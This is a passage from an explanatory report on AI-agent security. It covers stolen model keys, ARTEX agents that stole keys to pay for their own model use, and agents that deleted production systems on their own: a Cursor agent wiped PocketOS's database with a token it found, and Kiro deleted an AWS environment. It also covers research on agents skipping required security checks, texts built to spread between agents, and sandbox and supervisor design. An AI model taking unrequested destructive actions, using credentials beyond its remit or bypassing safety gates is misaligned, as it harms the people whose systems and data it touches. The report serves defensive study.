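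SecurityBrief reports that demand rose sharply for accounts with Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. Some malware that collects browser passwords now also looks for the configuration files of coding assistants, which may contain model keys in plain text. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who supply stolen login sessions with software that checks whether they still work. Some cheap access on this market comes from sellers who exploit free trials and promotional offers rather than from theft.

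Google also found a server that hosted Recon, an automated system for finding and managing stolen credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that it held more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services, and could check them in real time. It is unclear from the total how many were model keys or how many still worked.

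In a separate case, an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud account used a coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a credential theft campaign in under six hours. Google says the campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

### The ARTEX campaigns

In the autumn of 2026, Amazon reported on attackers who used agents to steal keys, then used those keys to pay for the model the agents ran on.

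The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An operator sets a goal, and the agents plan and carry out the steps. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Criminals were using it within weeks. The developer later withdrew the public code, but by then other users had made more than 12,000 copies.

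Amazon runs a network of decoy servers called MadPot. CJ Moses writes on Amazon's security blog that from 3 October to 5 November these servers captured requests from ARTEX agents, and that the requests included the agents' operating memory. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the decoys looked like popular services for accessing language models. The agents probably mistook them for a source of free model access. Each request carries the conversation so far, so an agent that used a decoy as its model sent Amazon its instructions and its record of the campaign.

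The largest campaign targeted AI applications on the public internet, including gateways such as LiteLLM and One API, and application builders such as Dify. The agents stole model keys from them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool, which supplied the model access for further searching. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation". The operators told the agents to prefer companies' production sites to personal projects and to grade each credential by what it gave access to.

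An operation like this can continue as long as the average stolen key provides more model use than the agents need to find it. Spending caps therefore also hinder the thieves' wider campaign by reducing the model use each key provides, but this may not be enough to stop them. According to an FBI alert described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers mostly run ARTEX on DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, so even a tightly capped key may cover a lot of searching.

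The captured records name hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them, and it couldn't independently verify every outcome, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. Such records can overstate an attack's success. The security company Check Point examined ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases exposed. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the agents produced 400,791 messages and the attacker earned nothing, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). The agents had sometimes mistaken a successful reply from a service for a successful theft. A claim that a model key works is easier to check, although a decoy that answers like a real model service could pass that check too.

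Amazon attributes the activity with moderate confidence to several separate groups linked to China. It cites simplified Chinese in the prompts, Chinese time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. The operators had also told the agents to exclude targets in mainland China. This evidence fits Chinese-speaking operators well, but the language and time zone would look the same whether they were ordinary criminals or worked for the state. The use of ARTEX adds little evidence about who they were, since anyone could download it.

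It isn't clear that the campaigns have ended. Cybernews writes that Amazon disrupted the main one on 5 November, but in Amazon's summary that date is only the last day of the captured requests.

### Usage alerts

METR discovered the theft when it realised that the increase in usage didn't come from any of its evaluations. An organisation with irregular workloads could check for this every day by giving each project a budget and investigating any spending that the budgets don't cover. At METR, this might have reduced three weeks of theft to a day or two. An alert on total spending would have been less useful, because a large legitimate project could also have set it off.

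The booking company can notice theft more easily. If its maintenance agent normally costs $50 a day, a thief spending at the METR rate would push the bill to more than 500 times the usual amount. A thief who spends only another $20 a day might escape notice, but would get little use from the key.

A normal bill in the first week after a key leaks does not mean the key is safe to keep. Attackers tried Permiso's bait key within minutes, but SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that heavy use began only about 40 days later.

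METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and begun monitoring for unusual use. It has also worked to remove false alarms, which matters because its staff had learned to ignore the kind of error that might have warned them.

### Keys restricted by source and use

Some services let the owner restrict a key to particular network addresses. If METR's key had worked only from METR's own network, the researcher's personal machine couldn't have used it and the dashboard would have had no working key to steal. Restricting the key to the personal machine would have helped less, because the attacker had lasting access to that machine and could have sent requests from there. In the credential theft campaign that Google described, the attacker also worked from inside the victim's cloud account, so the requests came from legitimate addresses.

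Usage restrictions limit which models or operations a key works for. METR already had one such restriction, since it separated public models from sensitive ones. A key limited to one cheap model would also have been worth less to the thief.

Columbus Post describes a case, investigated by the network company Cloudflare, in which a stolen token had no address restrictions or rate limits. Investigators saw about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, although Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded. A limit of ten such requests an hour would have blocked nearly all of them, but even one successful copy can be serious, so rate limits are better at containing the cost of stolen computation than at protecting data.

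### Rotation

Rotation, which means replacing a key at regular intervals and revoking the old one, works best against someone who has copied a key once and can't return. With weekly rotation, a thief who copied a key on its first day could still have spent about $200,000 at the METR rate before the key stopped working. And if the researcher had put each new key on the same machine, the METR attacker could have come back for it.

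Many owners don't revoke keys even after a leak. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of the leaked credentials that researchers tested still authenticated, and that 768 keys gave full control of an account. Automatic containment by the cloud provider is no substitute for revoking the key. AWS told Permiso about its leaked key on the day of the upload, 25 June 2024, and applied a quarantine policy on 1 August. Heavy use began a few days later, 40 days after the upload.

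Short-lived, scoped tokens avoid much of this problem if the provider accepts them. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*, Amazon advises customers to keep long-term access keys out of application configurations.

### Dashboards off the public internet

If METR's dashboard had been reachable only through a private network, the broken login alone wouldn't have let a stranger in. With a credential proxy, a stranger who got in couldn't have taken the model key but could still have given the agent tasks at METR's expense.

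Attackers probe new services soon after they go online. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports on an AWS study of decoys run by the company. The median time from a decoy's launch to the first attempt to exploit AI software on it fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest contact in 2026 came after 87 seconds. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Because the targets were decoys, these figures don't show how many real systems attackers broke into, but they suggest that it is unsafe to put a dashboard online a few days before fixing its login.

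In a second incident in May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly to gain access to advanced models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public viewer for evaluation records. A bug could have given outsiders unpublished data, including sensitive-model data that METR had stored there by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

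METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public application can't expose internal data. That separation alone wouldn't have prevented the March theft, because the dashboard ran on a machine outside METR's infrastructure. METR has therefore tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside machines and now requires a security review before a researcher makes an application public.

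## How errors and outages spread through connected agents

METR's loss began with a theft, but an agent with valid credentials can do as much damage when nobody is attacking it. When agents read each other's output, one agent's mistake can spread to many others, whether or not an attacker caused it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

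1. During a routine task in the staging environment, the agent came across a credential that didn't match.
2. The model decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. The agent looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The token gave access to everything in the account, including production.
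5. The agent sent a single deletion request. Railway's API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume that held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails.

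*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, matches most of this. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately, with no option to undo. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. However, Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and it recovered all the data.

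Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane on Sunday. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had still been waiting to hear whether recovery was possible, so most of the delay came from reaching someone who could start it.

Railway has since changed the API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It also plans to revise the page where customers create tokens.

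### Model, token and API

Any one of three changes would have prevented the loss or made it brief. The model could have stopped and asked about the mismatch, the token could have had narrower permissions so that the API rejected the request, or the API could have delayed permanent deletion so that PocketOS had time to undo it.

The model made the worst decision. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause. The model wrote it afterwards from a conversation that contained both the rules and the deletion, so it could have produced a plausible explanation whatever had led to the call. The incident does show that written rules didn't restrain the agent. Crane agrees and wants enforcement in the API and the token system.

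Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation or environment. Abdelwahab answered that customers could already create tokens for a single project and environment, but conceded that the token creation page didn't make this obvious. Both seem partly right. A token limited to staging couldn't have affected production. But except for the access that users grant to outside applications, none of the token types Abdelwahab lists can be limited to particular operations, so a production token meant for managing web domains might still have allowed the deletion.

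ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, who calls the incident an access control failure. His company sells access management, but his view is reasonable, because token permissions and API checks can block a request every time, while a model can't be relied on to refuse it. PocketOS is also partly responsible for the loss, since its newest usable backup outside the deleted volume was three months old.

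### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in one region. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder adds that Amazon had told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon now requires peer review for production access.

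These accounts are compatible. The role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro chose to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but the engineer would also have had to decide to do it. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* notes that Amazon sells such agents to its customers, which gives the company a reason to emphasise the role. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources.

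Amazon also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes an earlier Amazon statement about "both instances", in which the company said the second didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. There was probably a second incident that AWS customers didn't notice.

### Retries and repeated actions

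A program that gets an error from a service often tries again. This works well when a single request was lost, but it can make an outage worse when several layers of software all retry. Suppose the booking company's maintenance agent needs a file from cloud storage. Its integration code calls a connector, which calls a software library, which calls the storage service. The integration code, connector and library each make up to four attempts before reporting failure.

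During an outage, the library calls the service four times and gives up. The connector tries the library four times, which makes 16 calls. The integration code tries the connector four times, so one request turns into

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls.

The model can add a fourth layer of retries, because it receives the failure as a tool result and may request the same file again. Four such requests would produce 256 calls.

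Tests with occasional errors rarely reveal the problem. If each call fails with probability q, independently of the others, the three layers together behave like one loop of up to 64 attempts. The average number of calls is then

(1 − q^64) / (1 − q).

That gives about 2 calls when half of them fail, about 10 when 90% fail, and 64 when all fail. So the load is greatest when the service is down and has to recover. The extra calls can also use up a quota that other programs share. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who exhausts a shared quota so that another agent's security scan fails. Runaway retries could cause the same failure by accident.

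Retrying is riskier when the request changes something. Suppose another of the company's agents asks a payment service for an €80 refund. The service pays it, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the integration code has no confirmation that the refund was paid, so it sends the request again, and the customer receives €160.

The usual remedy is to make the operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The integration code gives the refund a unique identifier and sends the same identifier with every attempt. If the payment service has already processed that identifier, it returns the earlier result and does not issue a second refund.

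With agents, this can fail if the model itself repeats the call, because the integration code may treat the repeat as a new refund and give it a new identifier. The model may also word the reason differently the second time, so the two requests don't match exactly. Deriving the identifier from the booking is safer, so that a second refund for the same booking needs a person's approval.

### Stored errors and shared providers

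A mistake saved in an agent's memory can influence later tasks, just as an attacker's note can. If the maintenance agent writes code based on a wrong note about the calendar's date format, deleting the note doesn't fix the code. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) recommends access controls on every memory store and validation of what the agent retrieves from it. It also warns that agents that repeatedly critique their own output can reinforce a bias or waste resources if the number of repetitions isn't limited.

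The hosted model can also change while the company's own code stays the same. Providers often offer a model under a general name and decide which version that name refers to. Ma and colleagues had to assume that "DeepSeek Flash" meant V4-Flash, and they note that the amount of text their two Qwen models accept depends on the version in service. A new version might retry more often or use a tool differently, and every agent that uses the name would change at once, including any agent that checks another's work. The company can request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and regularly rerun a set of standard tasks to detect changes. If the provider eventually retires the fixed version, the company will still have to switch.

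Outages also spread through shared providers. The Financial Times article mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that took many customers' sites and apps, including ChatGPT, offline. A company with no AWS account could therefore lose a service it relied on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software.

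An agent that needs several services at once is less reliable than any of them. If a task needs five services that fail independently and are each available 99.9% of the time, all five are available together about 99.5% of the time (0.999^5). That means roughly 3.6 hours of interruption a month, compared with 43 minutes for a single service.

Services in the same cloud region tend to fail together. This can reduce the total time lost, because the interruptions overlap, but it also makes a backup provider less useful. A gateway that switches to a second model provider doesn't help if the gateway and both providers depend on the failed region.

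### A simple model of spread between agents

Suppose each affected agent's output reaches m other agents, each of which adopts the error with probability p. One affected agent affects mp others on average, so the expected number of newly affected agents in round n is (mp)^n. The spread tends to grow if mp is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1.

The following figures are only an illustration, with m = 5:

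| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number affected by each agent (mp) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected newly affected agents in round 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| Expected newly affected agents in round 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
| Chance that the spread dies out by itself | 100% | 32% |

A modest change in p makes a large difference to the spread. Even with p = 0.3, the spread dies out about a third of the time because the first few agents happen not to pass the error on. A company that has seen several errors fade away therefore can't conclude that its system is below the threshold.

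In the model, every output reaches agents that haven't seen the error before, each agent decides independently whether to accept the error, and nobody corrects it. In a real system, the number of unaffected agents shrinks as the error spreads, and agents that use the same language model may all accept the error or all reject it.

### Experiments on spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that spread through ordinary cooperation. The researchers put one outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions and ran six common frameworks for teams of agents. In five, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

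In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error that started with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Later corrections also had more work to undo. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of work based on the error, compared with 3.9 rounds for a correction at step 6.

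Xie and colleagues give a threshold for more complicated networks, based on a matrix A that records which agents read which others. Growth begins when

βρ(A) > δ,

where β is the probability that an error passes along one connection in a round, ρ(A) is the matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue), and δ is the probability that an affected agent drops the error in a round. If every agent reads m others, ρ(A) equals m. If agents also drop the error after one round, so that δ is 1, the condition becomes mp > 1. In the experiments, the estimates of δ were between 0 and 0.025, which means that agents hardly ever corrected themselves.

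The researchers describe the threshold as a heuristic. It can be misleading for a one-way chain, where ρ(A) is zero but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

The 100% figures also depend on the notice being part of an agent's instructions. When the researchers sent a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result. Presenting the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix raised the success rate to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth. So a plain error from one agent may be less dangerous than these results suggest, unless another agent repeats it with more authority.

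*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracked whether later agents corrected, weakened, preserved or amplified a false claim. Its 500 main runs used chains of two or three agents. Experiments that count only whether agents adopt a false claim can miss partial correction.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested texts designed to spread an idea or goal by asking agents to pass it on. In one set-up, pairs of agents met briefly, and the integration code cleared the conversation before the next meeting, so a text survived only if an agent saved it in a file. The first agent passed the text on in 61% of meetings. Later agents did so in 55% of meetings if they had saved the text in a file that the software loads into their standing instructions, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. About 88% of affected agents had used the instruction file, so the average rate after the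 first agent was about 50%. At that rate, the spread would grow only if each agent met more than about two others.

These rates are high partly because an automated search had refined the texts to make them spread. The rates also varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the texts, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions almost stopped the spread. In a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, the same search failed to find a text that spread. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread such texts but no evidence that any was very successful.

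*AgentWorm* (2026) projects a more alarming result for a hypothetical network in which each agent has five contacts. Multiplying five by the measured success rates, 0.84 for the most susceptible model and 0.40 for the least, gives 4.20 and 2.00 newly affected agents for each affected agent. Even if operators clean half the affected agents in every cycle, 37% to 58% of agents remain affected in the projection. The result depends heavily on the assumed number of contacts. With two contacts, each affected agent running the least susceptible model would affect an average of 0.80 others, below the threshold of one needed to sustain the spread.

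Agents also differ widely in how much they spread an attack, which an average doesn't show. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that move between agents' memories. Of the 318 affected agents in its 12 runs, 53% passed nothing on, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. As fewer unaffected agents remained, the average number of agents that each affected agent passed the attack to fell below 1. If a company can identify its most connected agents, it should probably check their output first.

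### Limits, delays and separate backups

The simplest way to control retries is to allow them in only one layer, which reduces the 64 calls to four. The company can also set a retry budget that lets retries add, for example, at most 10% to normal traffic. If its agents normally send 100 requests a minute, an outage then produces at most 110 calls a minute, instead of the 6,400 that unrestricted nested retries could produce.

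After a set number of failures, a circuit breaker blocks all requests to a service for a while, then lets one through to see whether the service has recovered. Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to false claims. Their software sits between agents, splits each message into individual claims and compares these with claims it has already confirmed. It returns a claim that contradicts a confirmed one to the sender for correction. After a fixed number of failed corrections, it removes the claim and forwards the rest of the message.

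This software kept the error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how thoroughly it checked. The rate was 2.2% in a separate comparison without any defence, and 3.1% when the researchers left the checks on but turned off the blocking, so warnings alone barely helped. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens per successful task, and the fastest used about 21,000.

Rate and spending limits stop an agent that keeps repeating an action. They wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent deleted it with one call. Destructive operations should either be delayed or require approval from someone other than the agent. Crane suggests a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message.

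Unlike a confirmation, Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't interrupt legitimate work, but it helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its product stopped working. If an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens for a month, 48 hours is too short. The delay also works only if the agent's credential can't bypass it.

Provider-level recovery doesn't cover every kind of deletion either. In the Railway support forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that the cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's API, and Railway has safeguards for that. An agent with a database password could delete data the way this customer did.

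The booking company therefore needs backups that none of the agent's credentials can delete, preferably in a separate account with another provider, and it needs to practise restoring them. Crane thought for more than a day that three months of data might be gone, although Railway had a usable copy.

### Recovery that keeps the original restrictions

When a circuit breaker makes a service unavailable, an ordinary program stops, but an agent can create a new problem because its model may look for another way to finish the task. The PocketOS agent did this when it encountered the mismatched credential.

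Ma and colleagues tested whether agents drop security checks when they work around a failure. They gave seven models 12 kinds of task, in which the agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a file before uploading it, or check access rights before querying a database. In some of the 756 runs, they made this protective step fail.

When faults targeted that step, the agent went on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs that ended normally (16.5%). With faults at random points, this happened in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%). In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so a company that checked only the result wouldn't have noticed. Even without faults, the agents omitted a required protection in 84 of 251 runs.

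Clearer error messages didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, the agents received signed evidence that a protection was missing but continued anyway in 68 runs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 7 of 36 runs were unprotected when one failure was injected, and 20 of 36 were unprotected when three were injected.

The researchers' remedy, ARGUS, attaches the requirements to the action and leaves the agent free to choose how to meet them. For a proposed action a in state s, it works out which requirements are still unmet:

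U = {o ∈ O(P, a, s) | ¬Valid(o, E, s)}.

Here P is the set of rules the operator has fixed, O is the set of requirements those rules impose on the action, and E is the evidence collected so far. For an upload, O contains a scan and an authorisation. If the scanner fails, the agent may use another, but the scan remains in U until a scan succeeds. If the file changes afterwards, the old scan no longer counts. ARGUS can test a new plan on copies of the files, and it rechecks the requirements immediately before each real action.

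In a further experiment, 97 violations occurred in the 288 runs without ARGUS and none in the 576 runs with it. Ma and colleagues point out that a correctly built gate should allow no violations, so this result doesn't show that ARGUS would cover everything in a production system.

When ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions during a fault, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also listed the missing requirements and how to meet them, GPT-4o mini finished 21 of 33. With this added guidance, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro already finished nearly all its tasks with blocking alone.

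Permissions can also change while an agent is recovering. In scripted tests, the basic version of ARGUS allowed all 112 operations that relied on outdated permissions, such as revoked ones. A version that checked current permissions before each operation rejected all 112.

ARGUS protects only operations that pass through it. An agent that finds a token in an unrelated file and sends its own request to a cloud provider, as happened at PocketOS, would bypass ARGUS unless the environment blocked that connection.

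## How isolated test environments are built

A gate such as ARGUS is useful only if the agent can't bypass it, and that depends on the environment the agent runs in. Before the booking company deploys its maintenance agent, it wants to know what the agent does with a hostile report such as issue 413. It needs a separate environment for this test, because an agent that followed the report in the real tracker and cloud account would do real damage.

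### Four requirements

A test environment has to contain any harm and behave enough like the real system for the results to apply to it. It also has to record what the agent did and return to a known state so that one run can't influence the next.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, build these requirements into their definition. An AI sandbox, for them, is an environment for testing an AI system that isolates the system, monitors it, lets people intervene and preserves evidence. They write it as a tuple S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R), which the booking company could fill in like this:

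| Part | Meaning | In the company's test |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The hosted model and the integration code |
| E | Environment | Copies of the website, tracker and storage |
| B | Boundary | A virtual machine and a firewall |
| C | Inputs the testers control | Issue reports and deliberate faults |
| M | Monitors | Records of processes, files and connections |
| I | Interventions | A stop switch; revoking credentials |
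| A | Preserved evidence | Logs, software versions, test reports |
| R | Remaining risk | Unknown flaws; attacks nobody tried |

A container that confines an agent but records nothing doesn't meet this definition. It might prevent damage, but the company would learn little from it.

The framework separates two kinds of failure. In a containment breach, the agent causes harm outside the test environment. In the other kind, someone or something corrupts the evidence, for instance by altering the logs, and the company deploys an unsafe agent because the test looked clean. A measure against one can worsen the other. For example, a connection that carries logs out of the environment may also carry commands or data across its boundary.

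Singh and colleagues include the agent itself among the possible attackers, since it may raise its score by improper means, hide unsafe behaviour or misuse its tools. They also want evidence that each control was active during the run, because a firewall rule in a configuration file doesn't show that the rule was enforced. Their framework organises evidence and was developed mainly for robots, vehicles and industrial systems. The paper reports no new experiments.

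### What each layer shares with the host

Isolation layers differ mainly in how much the agent's commands share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. Programs access these through requests to the kernel known as system calls.

In an ordinary container, every system call goes to the host's kernel. Administrators can narrow this access with Linux features such as seccomp, which blocks system calls that a program doesn't need, and Landlock, which limits the file paths it can open. Containers start quickly and use little memory. But a single kernel flaw, or a container started with administrator privileges by mistake, can expose the host and everything else on it.

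Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. The second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. An intruder who takes over the second kernel usually still needs a flaw in the host's kernel to reach the host. Some software runs more slowly or fails in this setup because gVisor doesn't reproduce every detail of Linux.

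A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few simulated devices. It shares the processor, the memory chips and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) with the host. Uchibeke reports that microVMs from E2B, a service that runs code for agents, start in about 150 milliseconds. At that speed, testers can use a new one for every run.

A separate physical machine shares no kernel or hypervisor with the company's other systems, but it may share their network, storage and administrator accounts. It costs more and takes longer to reset than a container or virtual machine.

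| Layer | Shared with the host or other systems | What a single flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel and hardware | The host and all its containers |
| Intercepting kernel | Host kernel, through fewer calls; hardware | The intercepting kernel; the host only if there is a second flaw |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor and hardware | The host and its other virtual machines |
| Separate machine | Network, management accounts, perhaps storage | That machine; others through whatever it shares |
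| Agent and supervisor in separate hardware-protected virtual machines | Hardware, firmware and processor time | The agent's machine; credentials and rules only if the supervisor's machine or the firmware fails |

None of these layers checks whether a permitted request makes sense. If the environment allows refunds, a microVM forwards a request to refund €80,000 the same way it forwards one for €80.

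### Airlock and the position of the supervisor

Most agent sandboxes include a supervisor, a program that enforces rules on file and network access, attaches credentials and writes the log. Where the supervisor runs matters as much as its rules, because if it shares a kernel with the agent, an agent that takes over the kernel can change the rules and rewrite the log.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, put the two in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor shields from each other and from the host's operating system. The researchers, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, built their design on OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own, so every connection goes through the supervisor's machine:

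1. The agent tries to open a connection, for example to its model provider. A small program beside it catches the call and forwards it through memory that only the two virtual machines can access.
2. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of request with a list that the user has approved.
3. A logging service writes the planned connection to an outside ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger confirms the entry.
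4. The supervisor opens the connection itself and replaces the fake credential that the agent holds with the real one.
5. It passes the reply back to the agent.

Requests for files take a similar path, but they don't wait for the ledger.

An agent that takes over its whole virtual machine can still only send requests that the supervisor checks. If the agent finds another route to the network, it has no real credentials to use there. If an intruder also takes over the supervisor's machine, the rules and credentials are lost and later log entries are worthless. Earlier entries survive in the ledger, except for the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups.

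The researchers measured the slowdown on 12 agent tasks, running each six times. The mean time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local work took 33% longer, but the total rose less because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The ledger raised the mean to 95.0 seconds, because each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second.

These figures come from a prototype. Airlock uses a security feature of Arm processors that no commercial chip offered when the researchers wrote, so they imitated it in software on a development board. They measured speed and didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. They based their case for Airlock's security on its design and didn't test it against attacks by capable agents. Their case also assumes that the supervisor's machine, which includes a full Linux kernel, handles hostile requests correctly.

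Like the other layers, Airlock doesn't prevent the misuse of permitted services, such as comments on the tracker.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose the company runs its agent in a microVM behind a firewall, and each of these layers fails in 1% of test runs. If the failures are independent, both fail in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of runs. This figure is too low if one event can defeat both layers. An administrator might copy the same faulty template to both, for example, or a stolen management account might control both.

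Let q be the failure rate of each layer and β the share of its failures that come from a common cause. The chance that both fail is then approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q = 1% and β = 10%, the common cause contributes 0.1% and the independent failures contribute 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent layers. In 10,000 runs, the company should expect both layers to fail in about 11, instead of one.

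The formula also indicates which improvement helps most:

| Change | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None (q = 1%, β = 10%) | 0.108% |
| Halve the failure rate of both layers | 0.052% |
| Reduce the common share from 10% to 1% | 0.020% |
| Add a third layer with the same common cause | 0.100% |

A third layer adds almost no protection here, because the event that defeats the first two also defeats it. The company would gain more by having different people configure the two layers and giving each layer its own management account. Singh and colleagues also argue, without giving numbers, that controls can fail together when they depend on the same sensor, clock or source of authority.

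The example assumes that failures are random, which is more accurate for mistakes than for attacks. A hypervisor flaw is present in every run, so once an agent has found a way to exploit it, the failure rate for similar runs may be close to 100%.

### Network access

The safest choice is to block all outbound traffic, so that the agent's commands can reach only services inside the environment. The model is hosted outside it, but the container doesn't need a connection to the model if the integration code runs outside the container, calls the model and passes only the commands in.

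Without egress, the booking company's test scripts can't download packages. The testers can fetch what the task needs beforehand and serve it from inside. They use a package mirror in place of the public registries, and for web research they can save pages and replay them. Every run then gets the same content, which makes comparisons fair. But the agent can't open pages that nobody saved, and saved pages become outdated. The mirror also has to be complete before the test starts. If it fetches missing packages on demand, the agent's requests trigger traffic to the public internet, and the environment is no longer closed.

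An approved list offers more freedom, with a proxy that forwards requests to named destinations and refuses all others. Its safety depends on what each destination accepts, since a code-sharing site receives uploads as well as serving downloads. Airlock therefore checks the type of request along with the destination. Uchibeke describes ceLLMate, a more detailed version for agents that operate a browser. It translates web requests into actions, such as posting a message, and refuses any action without a rule. It stopped all 12 imitation attacks in its test and added 7–15% to response times. Twelve attacks are too few to show much about how it would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

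Live internet access is the most realistic option and the hardest to justify. Online content changes between runs, so nobody can repeat a test exactly, and a mistaken request reaches somebody's real server. Live access makes sense only for questions that testers can't answer with the other options, and only when the environment contains no valuable credentials and a person is watching.

Name lookups must be contained like other traffic. When a program looks up a web address, it sends a query to a DNS server, which translates the name into an IP address. That query may leave the environment even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows. A closed environment therefore needs its own DNS server that answers only for names inside it.

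### Simulated services and decoy credentials

A simulated API accepts the same requests as the real service but keeps all its data inside the environment. It has to update that data as the agent acts, which a fixed list of replies can't do. If the maintenance agent deletes a booking, the next query has to show that it is gone. The simulation should also produce errors and delays so the company can see how the agent retries requests and works around failures.

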